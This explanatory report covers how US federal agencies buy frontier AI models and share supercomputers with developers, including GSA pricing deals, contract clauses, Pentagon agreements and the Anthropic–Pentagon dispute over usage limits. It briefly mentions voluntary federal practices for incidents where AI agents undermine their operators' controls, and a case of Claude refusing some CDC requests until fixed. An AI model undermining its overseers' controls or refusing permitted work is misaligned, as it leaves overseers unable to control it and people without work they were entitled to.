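# Federal AI procurement and private developers' access to government supercomputers in the United States

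## How the federal government supports AI developers, and what counts as a condition

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The United States government supports them in two main ways. It buys their models for its own staff, and it shares publicly funded supercomputers, laboratory sites and data with them. Both kinds of support can come with conditions, which are terms a company accepts in return for the money or computing time. Many of these terms protect the government's data or set how officials may use a model. A condition does not necessarily concern the safety of the model itself, and the labels officials give their rules are a poor guide to whether it does.

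### Two channels

OpenAI's agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, is a straightforward purchase. From October 1, 2026 to the end of 2028, agencies pay half the usual price for ChatGPT models, with no platform fee and no minimum spend, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. In the year before, each participating agency paid one dollar, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2026). At that price, OpenAI presumably wanted users rather than revenue, and by its own count more than a million government employees now have access. GSA calls these government-wide price deals OneGov agreements, and it has them with OpenAI's rivals too. Google's, for instance, now runs to February 28, 2027, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for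 Gemini*.

The clearest example of shared computing is the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy (DOE) program. President Trump created it in November 2025 to join the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one research system, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). In July 2026 DOE announced 278 awards to research teams drawn from 342 institutions. The teams get high-performance computing, advanced AI models and software for running AI agents, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that more companies took part in those awards than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits. The awards are therefore evidence that industry can use the program's computing, but they give little evidence of how much OpenAI or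 xAI uses it, because a company on one of these teams need not be a frontier developer.

Companies also contribute resources to the government. Wilkinson reports that 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the Genesis Mission's consortium of partners in October 2026. Nvidia pledged $1 billion of that, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million.

The two channels meet on the Genesis platform, where a scientist picks a commercial model, generates an access key and starts work. The narrator of DOE's demonstration video said there was "no waiting on procurement." Somebody must still have agreed terms with the model's developer, but the scientist has no part in setting them.

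### Who does what

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the President, sets policy for how they buy and use AI. GSA does much of the buying for civilian agencies. According to FedScoop's *GSA's OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, GSA officials want it to be the "one buyer" for the whole government because for decades agencies negotiated separately for identical software and often paid different prices.

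The Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War, buys AI separately from civilian agencies. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, separate from its OneGov deal. A federal court has also distinguished between civilian and military buying. After the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over limits on use, a federal judge in California ruled in August 2026 that the administration must lift its ban on Anthropic's models at federal agencies, but that the Pentagon could still bar them from its own work, as reported in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Gives US Agencies 50% Off Models, Ending $1 Per Year Deal* (2026).

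The Department of Energy (DOE) runs the largest supercomputers for open science, which is research that scientists can publish, and the National Science Foundation supports computing for academic researchers. The Commerce Department tests frontier models through a center at its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

None of these bodies licenses AI models. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets the government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Developers take part voluntarily (Fortune, 2026). The order expressly withholds authority for "any mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Eastern Mirror). Much of the government's influence over developers therefore has to come through contracts and awards. In May 2026, before the order was signed, *US relationship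 with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight* (Whitford, 2026) described federal contracts as the administration's mechanism of influence over these companies.

### How a rule reaches a company

Most federal rules about buying AI bind officials, and they apply to a company only once an official has written them into a document the company signs. The requirement that models be politically neutral changed during this process.

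Congress can pass a statute that binds anyone, including companies, or one that only gives agencies instructions. In the Advancing American AI Act, for example, Congress told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to find a way to keep agencies' AI contracts in line with OMB's own guidance.

An executive order binds the executive branch. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), Trump ordered agency heads in July 2025 to buy only large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind ChatGPT) that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles": truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order did not immediately require developers to change their models, because the duty fell on the agency heads. Outsiders can rarely enforce such orders, because presidents usually end them with a disclaimer that they create no right enforceable in court.

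OMB then turns orders and statutes into memoranda, which tell agencies what to do and by when. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), which is no longer in force, gave agencies until December 1, 2024 to bring certain AI contracts into line with OMB's risk rules. It exempted the intelligence agencies and any AI bought as a component of a national security system. An OMB memorandum can therefore bind most of the government without covering the uses that worry people most. It can also be undone quickly. Four months after Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, signed this one, Trump ordered OMB to modify and reissue it within 60 days, as Government Technology reported.

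The Federal Acquisition Regulation covers purchasing across the executive branch, and agencies add their own supplements, such as GSA's General Services Administration Acquisition Regulation (GSAR). These regulations have more force because they instruct contracting officers, the officials who sign contracts for the government. For example, GSA wrote in its first draft of an AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that the contracting officer "must insert" the clause in contracts for AI capabilities.

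An agency usually amends a regulation by publishing a proposal and taking comments. It can act faster by issuing a class deviation, which authorizes its own staff to depart from the regulation for a whole class of contracts. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), a memorandum by GSA's senior procurement executive, requires GSA's buyers to follow the deviation text in place of the codified text. They may use it at once, must use it from a listed date, and must continue until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. GSA used a class deviation for its LLM clause, which it issued on September 28, 2026. The deviation applies only to GSA's own contracting, so a department that negotiates an AI contract outside GSA does not have to follow it.

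Agency heads must follow the President's order, but only the contract clause binds the company. The neutrality requirement was softer by the time it reached that clause. GSA's June draft included the "unbiased AI principles." The final clause mostly drops that phrase and requires a contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

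Even then, two gaps remain, one in existing contracts and the other in the supply chain. Under the GSAR, a contracting officer may add a new clause to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", which means that the government gives something of value in return. When an agency buys ChatGPT from a reseller, the reseller signs the contract and OpenAI may be a subcontractor. The terms that apply to OpenAI then depend on flowdown, the terms that a main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors. In the final clause, GSA limited flowdown to subcontractors that handle government data.

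Most of this chain does not apply to shared computing, because the government is not buying anything. Conditions on an award appear in the funding announcement and in the agreement the recipient signs. DOE's Genesis announcement, for example, required large teams to include a private-sector partner. GSA's clause applies to purchases, so it would not cover a company that receives supercomputer time under such an award.

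### Four kinds of condition

Data and security conditions protect the government's information, and the GSA clause has many of them. Contractors may not train models on government data unless the contract expressly allows it, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, and they must generally keep that data on agreed premises or on services authorized by FedRAMP, the federal program that approves the security of cloud services. They have at most 72 hours to report a security incident that may affect the data.

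Permitted-use conditions govern what the customer may do with the model. In its March 2026 draft, GSA claimed a license to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", but it withdrew that term in June, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft would also have barred an AI system from refusing a request because of the vendor's discretionary policies, according to Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA removed that term too. Such conditions can also favor the developer, when the company forbids some uses and the government agrees.

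Neutrality conditions concern the slant of a model's answers. The "reasonable efforts" duty on accuracy is the current example. GSA also reserves the right to automatically test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content".

Model-safety conditions concern a model's dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its testing, and incidents in which it causes harm or escapes control. GSA's clause contains a clear example, which requires a contractor to notify the government within seven calendar days of a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints. This condition requires only notice, so a developer could loosen a guardrail and still comply by writing to the contracting officer within that period. The government would then have to decide whether to use its separate right to suspend the model.

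Another term in the clause is harder to classify. According to MeriTalk, the model must come with "commercially reasonable means" for officials to oversee it, intervene and trace what it did in work under the contract. This term is closest to model safety, but it covers only the agency's own use, not how the same model behaves during training or for another customer.

The word "safety" in a federal document does not always indicate this fourth kind. In Young's memorandum, "safety-impacting AI" meant AI that an agency *used* in a way that could affect people's safety, so whether a model fell into the category depended on its use. Some documents that deal only with model safety are not binding. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for incidents in which AI agents undermine their operators' controls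 without being instructed to. The practices, all of which are voluntary according to ExecutiveGov, include recommendations that developers confirm containment before agents resume work and that they notify the government.

A long list of conditions of one kind doesn't make up for the lack of another, though officials are sometimes tempted to treat it as if it did. Suppose a model runs on FedRAMP-authorized servers, never trains on agency data, answers factual questions accurately, and is available for every lawful purpose. It meets the first three kinds of condition in full, but it might still give a user sound instructions for making a pathogen, and its accuracy would make that answer more dangerous. Conversely, a developer with excellent safeguards against misuse can store an agency's files carelessly. Permitted-use terms may even work against safety. If GSA had kept its bar on refusals,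 it would plausibly have prohibited some that a developer had built in as a precaution, wherever the request itself was lawful.

### "Artificial intelligence" becomes "super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Hindustan Times published the full order in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Agencies don't have to rewrite earlier regulations, contracts or grants, so both sets of terms will be in use for years.

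For now, the order changes only the wording. It gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in the US Code, which includes ordinary software. Researchers, however, usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human. The legal meaning could still change, because the President's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*.

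The name of Commerce's testing center is the most likely to confuse readers. The center began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NSA has a Super Intelligence Security Center. DOE has adopted the term "super intelligence" for the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the same sort of research grants as before.

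### Timeline, January 2025 to December 2026

The entry for September 28, 2026 follows Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump orders OMB to revise its two AI memoranda within 60 days | Government Technology |
| July 2025 | Trump orders agencies to buy only LLMs that meet "Unbiased AI Principles" | White House |
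| August 2025 | GSA and OpenAI announce ChatGPT at $1 per agency for a year | MeriTalk |
| November 2025 | Trump launches the Genesis Mission | White House |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary vetting of frontier models | Fortune |
| July 2026 | DOE announces 278 Genesis Mission team awards | FedScoop |
| August 2026 | A federal judge rules that the administration must lift its ban on Anthropic's models at federal agencies | NDTV Profit |
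| September 28, 2026 | GSA issues its LLM clause as a class deviation | Mondaq |
| September 29, 2026 | Trump orders agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence" | Hindustan Times |
| October 8, 2026 | The White House announces $2.4 billion in company pledges to the Genesis consortium | Wilkinson |
| October 19, 2026 | GSA's LLM clause takes effect | MeriTalk |
| November 2026 | Google extends its OneGov agreement to February 28, 2027 | FedScoop |

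## Choosing how to buy: contracts, prices and security approval

An agency that wants a frontier model must decide what it needs, choose a contract, get the service through a security review, agree on a price and plan how it could leave. OMB's current rules for these steps date from April 2025, when its director, Russell Vought, replaced Young's memorandum. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) applies to contracts whose solicitations came out on or after September 30, 2025, and to renewal options that agencies exercise after that date. Like Young's memorandum, it exempts the intelligence agencies and components of national security systems. It also excludes common commercial products that contain some AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

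### Defining the need

The agency first convenes a team from across its offices, including people who know procurement, security and privacy. The team must identify the uses it can reasonably foresee and, as far as practicable, judge early whether any of them is "high-impact". Vought uses that label for AI whose output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects, for instance, someone's rights, safety or access to public services. A model that ranks disability claims would presumably qualify. For high-impact uses, the agency must tell vendors what documentation it will expect.

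This works well for a product with one job but less well for a general-purpose chatbot, because an agency that gives a chatbot to 50,000 people can't foresee most of what they will ask it. GSA's public guide for buyers, *Buy SI*, recommends starting with a small group of users and measuring the results. It also notes that software buyers already pay for may include a model.

### Four routes to a contract

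The Multiple Award Schedule is GSA's catalog of standing contracts. GSA negotiates the terms with a supplier in advance, and agencies then order on those terms. GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT in August 2025 (GSA, 2025).

A OneGov agreement adds a government-wide price to that catalog. Agencies use GSA's pre-negotiated terms, usually through a reseller, "instead of running separate procurements". Each agency still places and funds its own order, according to OpenAI's *A new offer for US government organizations*. Companies don't bid against one another for a single award, and GSA has accepted several rivals at once. A company that wants a limited-time deal sends GSA a short overview, a list of the products it already sells to the government and a proposed price, according to GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update* (2025). The public can see the headline prices, but GSA keeps the detailed ordering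 information on a site for government buyers. The terms are largely standard, so an agency with unusual needs may have to look elsewhere. Some agencies have used OneGov deals as a starting point for their own contracts outside GSA, a GSA official said in FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*.

Agencies can also get a model through a cloud provider or reseller they already use. This can be the quickest route, because the contract may already exist, but it puts another company between the agency and the developer. The $1 offer for Claude, for example, was available only through the Schedule contract of one reseller, Carahsoft. The intermediary can also withdraw the model. Palantir, which supplies software to the military, pulled Claude from its Defense Department platforms after talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon stalled, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for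 Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). A developer's discount may not apply to purchases through an intermediary, since OpenAI's, for instance, covers only "eligible first-party usage".

The military can also use other transaction agreements. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes them as a flexible but legally binding way to fund research and prototypes without all the regulations of a traditional contract. They leave the most room for special terms because the two sides write much of the agreement themselves.

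| Route | Speed | Competition | Publicity | Room for special terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple Award Schedule | Fast, because the contract exists | Among suppliers in the catalog, though a product may have only one seller | Catalog prices are public | Limited |
| OneGov agreement | Very fast, because the price is settled too | Companies make separate offers and GSA can accept several | Headline prices are public, detailed ordering information is for buyers | Limited, because GSA standardizes the terms |
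| Cloud provider or reseller | Immediate if an existing contract covers the model | Often over once the agency has chosen its provider | Low, because the model may be one item in a larger bill | Depends on the intermediary's own deal with the developer |
| Other transaction agreement | Fast for a newly written agreement | Varies | Parties and ceiling announced, terms often not | Wide |

Vought wants agencies to favor competition whichever way they buy. He says they should seek out new entrants and can give credit to vendors that charge uniform public prices and avoid minimum spending requirements or "exclusive discounts" that concentrate spending on one company. OneGov only partly fits this approach. OpenAI's current deal has no minimum, and GSA also offers several rivals' products, but a special price for government is not a uniform public price.

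### The defense agreements of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, "each with a $200M ceiling". The ceilings total $800 million, but a ceiling is only the most the government may spend under an agreement. The obligations, which are the amounts the government had legally committed, were very small.

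The Pentagon had signed OpenAI's agreement in June, obligating $1,999,998, or one percent of the ceiling. It obligated the same amount to Anthropic, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, an entry in a commercial database of federal awards, and to Google, according to EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025). EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) reports the same amount for the fourth agreement, with AIQ Phase LLC. AIQ Phase is presumably xAI's contracting entity, since its agreement has the next number in the series and the same date. The four obligations total just under $8 million.

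By March 31, 2026, the Pentagon had extended its $200 million agreement with OpenAI to June 2027, but the total obligated was still $2.0 million and the potential value had risen by only one dollar, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) had contrasted the award with the usual Pentagon technology contract, which guarantees only a small share of a huge headline number. Because the project was due to finish in about a year, OpenAI seemed likely to receive the full sum soon, but that reading has not held up well. The Pentagon may well have paid OpenAI under other agreements, and it could still add money to this one.

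Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, examined 1,743 federal contracts dating from September 2023 to March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion out of a potential $91.8 billion, or about eight percent. Agencies normally obligate less than a contract's ceiling, but this gap is unusually wide. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9 percent of the potential value. These totals are rough because a keyword search misses AI contracts whose descriptions don't use either term and includes some that are only loosely about AI.

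Evidence on competition is also limited. Denford and colleagues found that full and open competition was the most common approach, but that agencies awarded a significant number of contracts without any competition. HigherGov lists the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements as competed, but gives the number of bidders as "Not Applicable".

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced another set of agreements, this time to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The eight companies were SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover "lawful operational use" (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*) on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's tiers for its most sensitive data. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reported that one stated aim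 was to avoid dependence on a single vendor. Anthropic, still in dispute with the Pentagon, was not among the eight.

Outsiders know even less about these agreements than about those of 2025. WinBuzzer reports that officials gave no contract values and did not say which models would run first. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) about how little the department was telling Congress and the public about its use of the tools. Biddle (2026) explained in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Outsiders may therefore need to take legal action to find out whether a defense agreement includes a safety condition.

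### Security approval

For civilian buyers, GSA's guide requires cloud providers to have FedRAMP authorization or to be "in the process of obtaining" it, so a company can start selling before its review is complete. An official at the agency must sign an authorization to operate before anyone uses the system. GSA encourages agencies to build on authorizations others have already granted, which saves time and money.

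The AI products that GSA promoted in 2025 were at different stages of security approval, which buyers could not tell from the prices alone. Claude for Government supported work at FedRAMP High, the level for the most sensitive unclassified data. Google's cloud products also had High authorization. For xAI, GSA offered an "upgrade path" to subscriptions aligned with FedRAMP, which implies that the basic 42-cent version of Grok did not yet meet that standard.

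Classified networks have their own approval process. Newer AI suppliers said the military now brings them onto secret and top-secret systems in less than three months, down from 18 months or more, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. These suppliers benefit from the faster process, and their figure doesn't show whether the military added staff or dropped checks.

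FedRAMP covers matters such as who can access the system and how the provider protects data. It does not examine the model's behavior, and the model can change after the review. In 2025 GSA advertised "continuous updates" to Anthropic's models as a benefit of the deal, so an agency could be using a quite different model months after it started.

### The offers of a dollar or less, and what replaced them

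In August and September 2025, GSA announced four AI offers priced at $1 or less. OpenAI came first, offering ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 (GSA, 2025). Six days later, Anthropic matched that price and opened its offer to Congress and the courts as well (GSA, 2025). Google charged $0.47 for a package that included video generation and ready-made AI agents (GSA, 2025). xAI charged $0.42 for 18 months of Grok and provided engineers to help agencies set it up (GSA, 2025).

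| Company | Offer of 2025, per agency | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 for one year | From October 2026 to December 2028: no license fee, 50% off usage |
| Anthropic | $1 for up to one year | Extended, then replaced in October 2026: 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47, announced as valid through 2026 | Extended twice at the same price, to February 28, 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 for 18 months | Still running, to March 2027 |

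Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, also has an offer, at $0.25 per agency until March 2027.

The OpenAI and Anthropic renewals changed both the price and the unit of sale. Agencies now pay for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An agency whose staff ignore the tool pays almost nothing, but paying by token also makes bills hard to predict. An analyst at the research firm Forrester warned in FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that a small group of heavy users can account for much of the cost.

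Supporters of the cheap offers can point to how quickly agencies took them up. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, making AI tools available to about 3.4 million people. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a long acquisition. A NASA procurement official said the deals had helped his agency "prove value". These are real advantages, especially for an agency that would otherwise have spent a year writing requirements for a product nobody there had used.

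The savings figures are more doubtful. GSA claims about $1.4 billion in savings from its AI agreements, which have expanded access for roughly 3.5 million employees, or about $400 each. A GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that ChatGPT Enterprise had cost $191 per user per year on the Schedule before the dollar offer. Some employees' access to several tools could explain the difference, but the total probably counts as savings the discounts on many subscriptions that agencies would never have bought at full price.

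Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, has made the main case against the offers. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, she argues that the real costs come later, once staff have built their work around a tool and the agency has lost its negotiating leverage. She thinks this dependence comes more from habit than from technology. She also notes that the Federal Acquisition Regulation warns against below-cost entry pricing, where a company sells at a loss to win business and recovers the money afterwards. The GSA official responsible for the deals has said that prices will "eventually increase". Taking the tools away also carries a risk, since staff may turn to unapproved ones. In a Thomson Reuters study, 27 percent of government professionals said they already used AI tools their organization had not approved.

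So far the renewals partly support Tillipman. Prices rose as she expected, but GSA still obtained large discounts with no minimum spend, which suggests that competition among the developers has preserved some of GSA's leverage. GSA calls OpenAI's new pricing "stable", but the 50% discount applies to a list price that OpenAI sets. Unless the agreement also caps that list price, OpenAI could charge agencies more without breaking the agreement.

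### A worked example

Take an agency with 50,000 staff that accepted OpenAI's offer in 2025. In year one it paid $1.

In year two, the standard price would be $15 per user per month plus usage, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). The license fees alone would come to $9 million a year, close to the $9.55 million the agency would have paid at the old Schedule price. Usage is harder to estimate, but if each employee used $10 worth of tokens a month at list price, it would add $6 million a year. Under the OneGov agreement, the agency pays no license fee and half the list price for usage.

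Switching to another supplier also costs money. If we assume that each employee loses four hours to retraining and moving saved work, at $60 an hour in pay and benefits, the switch costs $240 per employee, not counting any technical work.

| | Licenses | Usage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one, introductory offer | included | included | $1 |
| Year two, OneGov price | $0 | $3 million | $3 million |
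| Year two, standard commercial price | $9 million | $6 million | $15 million |
| Switching supplier in year two, once | | | $12 million |

On these assumptions, switching would cost as much as four years of ChatGPT at the OneGov price. Even if a rival were free, the agency wouldn't recover that cost before OpenAI's 27-month agreement ended. If the agency compared costs over two years, OpenAI could triple the bill to $9 million a year before switching to a rival at $3 million a year would save money. This is the dependence that Tillipman describes, and it can arise without any technical barrier.

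The result depends heavily on the hours lost. If each person needed only one hour, switching would cost $3 million, and the agency could credibly threaten to leave. Having fewer active users would matter less, because the usage and retraining bills would both fall. But if 1,000 employees, two percent of the staff, began running agents that each used an extra $500 of tokens a month, the OneGov bill would double to $6 million.

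Most of the cost of switching is staff time, which doesn't appear on any invoice. An agency that looks only at its software budget will therefore underestimate that cost.

### Planning the exit

Vought requires agencies' AI contracts to protect against vendor lock-in. The contracts can, for example, require the vendor to help transfer knowledge, make data and models portable, grant rights to code produced under the contract, and price transparently. Once an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should agree with the vendor on how it will get its data back, in what format, and when its access will end. Agencies should also decide in advance, where feasible, what would make them stop using a system, such as a rise in cost or a fall in performance.

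His rules on data are stricter. Contracts must permanently bar the vendor from using an agency's non-public inputs and outputs to train publicly or commercially available AI unless the agency explicitly consents. The vendor may keep agency information only when the contract's purpose reasonably requires it.

The memorandum may not have covered the first cheap offers. GSA announced all four before the rules took effect on September 30, 2025, although it cited the memorandum in its ChatGPT and Claude releases as a policy the offers supported. The lock-in terms would also have solved only part of the problem, because an agency can require a vendor to return its files but would still have to retrain its staff if it switched.

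In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove the company's tools over six months. Some staff and contractors were reluctant because they thought Claude was better than the alternatives. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), the department was poised by September 11 to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October. This suggests that a very large organization can change suppliers in about seven months when its leadership insists. A civilian agency unhappy with a price increase would have much less authority to force such a change.

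The department has also made it easier to switch models again. GenAI.mil, its shared AI portal, offered Gemini first and added Grok and ChatGPT on August 31, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Staff who already use several models have less to relearn when one becomes unavailable. Civilian agencies could also give staff several models while Google's and xAI's offers cost less than a dollar, but those prices end in February and March 2027.

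## Agreeing what the government may use a model for

Developers publish usage policies that list what customers must not do with their models. When the customer is a government agency, the two sides must agree whether the policy still applies. They can leave it in force, so that the developer sets the limits. They can override it with an any-lawful-use term, which lets the government use the model for any lawful purpose. Or they can drop most of the policy and write a few named limits into the contract. Most of the public evidence about such terms comes from a dispute between the Pentagon, which wants any lawful use, and Anthropic, which insisted on two named limits.

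### One request under different wordings

Suppose an agency buys the phone-location records of several million Americans from a data broker. It wants to use a model to work out where each person lives, works and worships, and whom they meet. The agency's lawyers have concluded that it does not need a warrant.

If the developer's usage policy governs and prohibits mass surveillance, the agency can't use the model for it, even if the courts would find the surveillance lawful. The developer also interprets the policy and can usually revise it, so the permitted uses could change during the contract.

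Under an any-lawful-use term, the agency can start at once. The developer may think the lawyers are wrong, but the contract gives it no grounds to object. A court could later overrule the lawyers, although the people in the records might never find out that anyone had analyzed their movements. If Congress banned this kind of analysis, the contract would no longer permit it, even without an amendment.

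The effect of a named limit depends on its wording. A ban on "mass surveillance of Americans" would presumably rule out the project. It is less clear whether it would stop the agency from tracing the 4,000 phones that passed a military base last week, unless the contract defines "mass". A ban on "unlawful mass surveillance" would stop neither, because the agency's lawyers consider both lawful. The word "unlawful" makes the limit equivalent to an any-lawful-use term, so an outsider who hears that a contract prohibits mass surveillance needs to read the clause to know what it rules out.

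| Wording | Map several million people's movements | Trace 4,000 phones near a base | Who settles a doubtful case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's policy, with a ban on mass surveillance | No | Depends on the policy | The developer |
| Any lawful use | Yes | Yes | The government's lawyers, unless a court steps in |
| Named limit: no mass surveillance of Americans | No | Unclear without a definition | Whoever the contract names |
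| Named limit: no *unlawful* mass surveillance | Yes | Yes | The government's lawyers, unless a court steps in |

Even when a contract allows any lawful use, a model can still refuse a request because its developer trained it to. For example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 until Anthropic and its partners worked on a fix, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

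### GSA's draft and its retreat

GSA's March 2026 draft clause for civilian contracts would have given the government a license "for any lawful Government purpose," overriding the developer's usage policy. It would also have barred refusals based on a vendor's discretionary policies, including refusals by the model itself. Under the draft, the agency in the example could have run its analysis, and the developer would arguably have broken the contract if the model had refused.

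Of the two, the license was easier for a company to accept, because a developer can waive its own policy with a signature, but removing trained refusals may require building a different version of the model. It would also be hard to tell which refusals came from a "discretionary" policy, because developers train models on broad principles as well as lists of forbidden tasks.

GSA withdrew both provisions in June and appears not to have restored either in the clause it issued in September. GSA's standard clause therefore no longer specifies which of the three wordings applies. The developer's ordinary terms presumably apply unless an agency negotiates something else. An agency that wants to analyze location data in bulk has to check those terms for each product it uses.

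### The Pentagon's rule and the companies that accepted it

By contrast, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose title is now Secretary of War, instructed the Pentagon on January 9, 2026, to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract to buy AI services. The instruction appeared in a memorandum on AI strategy, under a heading that contrasted "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

The main public evidence of what OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to is the phrase "lawful operational use" in the department's announcement of the classified-network agreements in May. The phrase suggests that the three companies accepted the department's position, but the announcement does not establish the contract terms. It is also unclear whether the word "operational" narrows the permission.

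OpenAI may have obtained an additional safeguard. In a message to staff in February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon as "safety theater". A rival's angry description is poor evidence of what the safeguard does, but it suggests that OpenAI's deal included one. The public knows little about Google's and xAI's terms beyond the phrase in the announcement. Outsiders could not say with confidence whether any of the three contracts would permit the location analysis, although the published wording suggests they would.

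### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Most of the facts about the negotiations are undisputed. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set them out in her order, drawing on emails and sworn statements from both sides.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one and by January 2026 allowed, for example, analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets without a person making the decision. While both prohibitions were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed the two-year prototype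 agreement described in the previous section.

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, then exchanged draft language by email from December 4 to March 4.

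Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. The weapons limit is close to a model-safety condition because it depends on what the model can do reliably. The surveillance limit is mainly about what the government ought to do, and a more capable model would increase Anthropic's concern.

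The sides also disagreed about exceptions. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get one. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But an exception that requires a phone call would be of little use to a commander with minutes to act, so the offer understandably alarmed officials.

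Both sides argued their positions publicly in January and February. Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on governments' use of AI, while Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". They met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless it accepted all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on February 27. That designation lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its systems and its contractors' work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what is needed for national defense. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as too risky to use and the second treats it as necessary for national defense.

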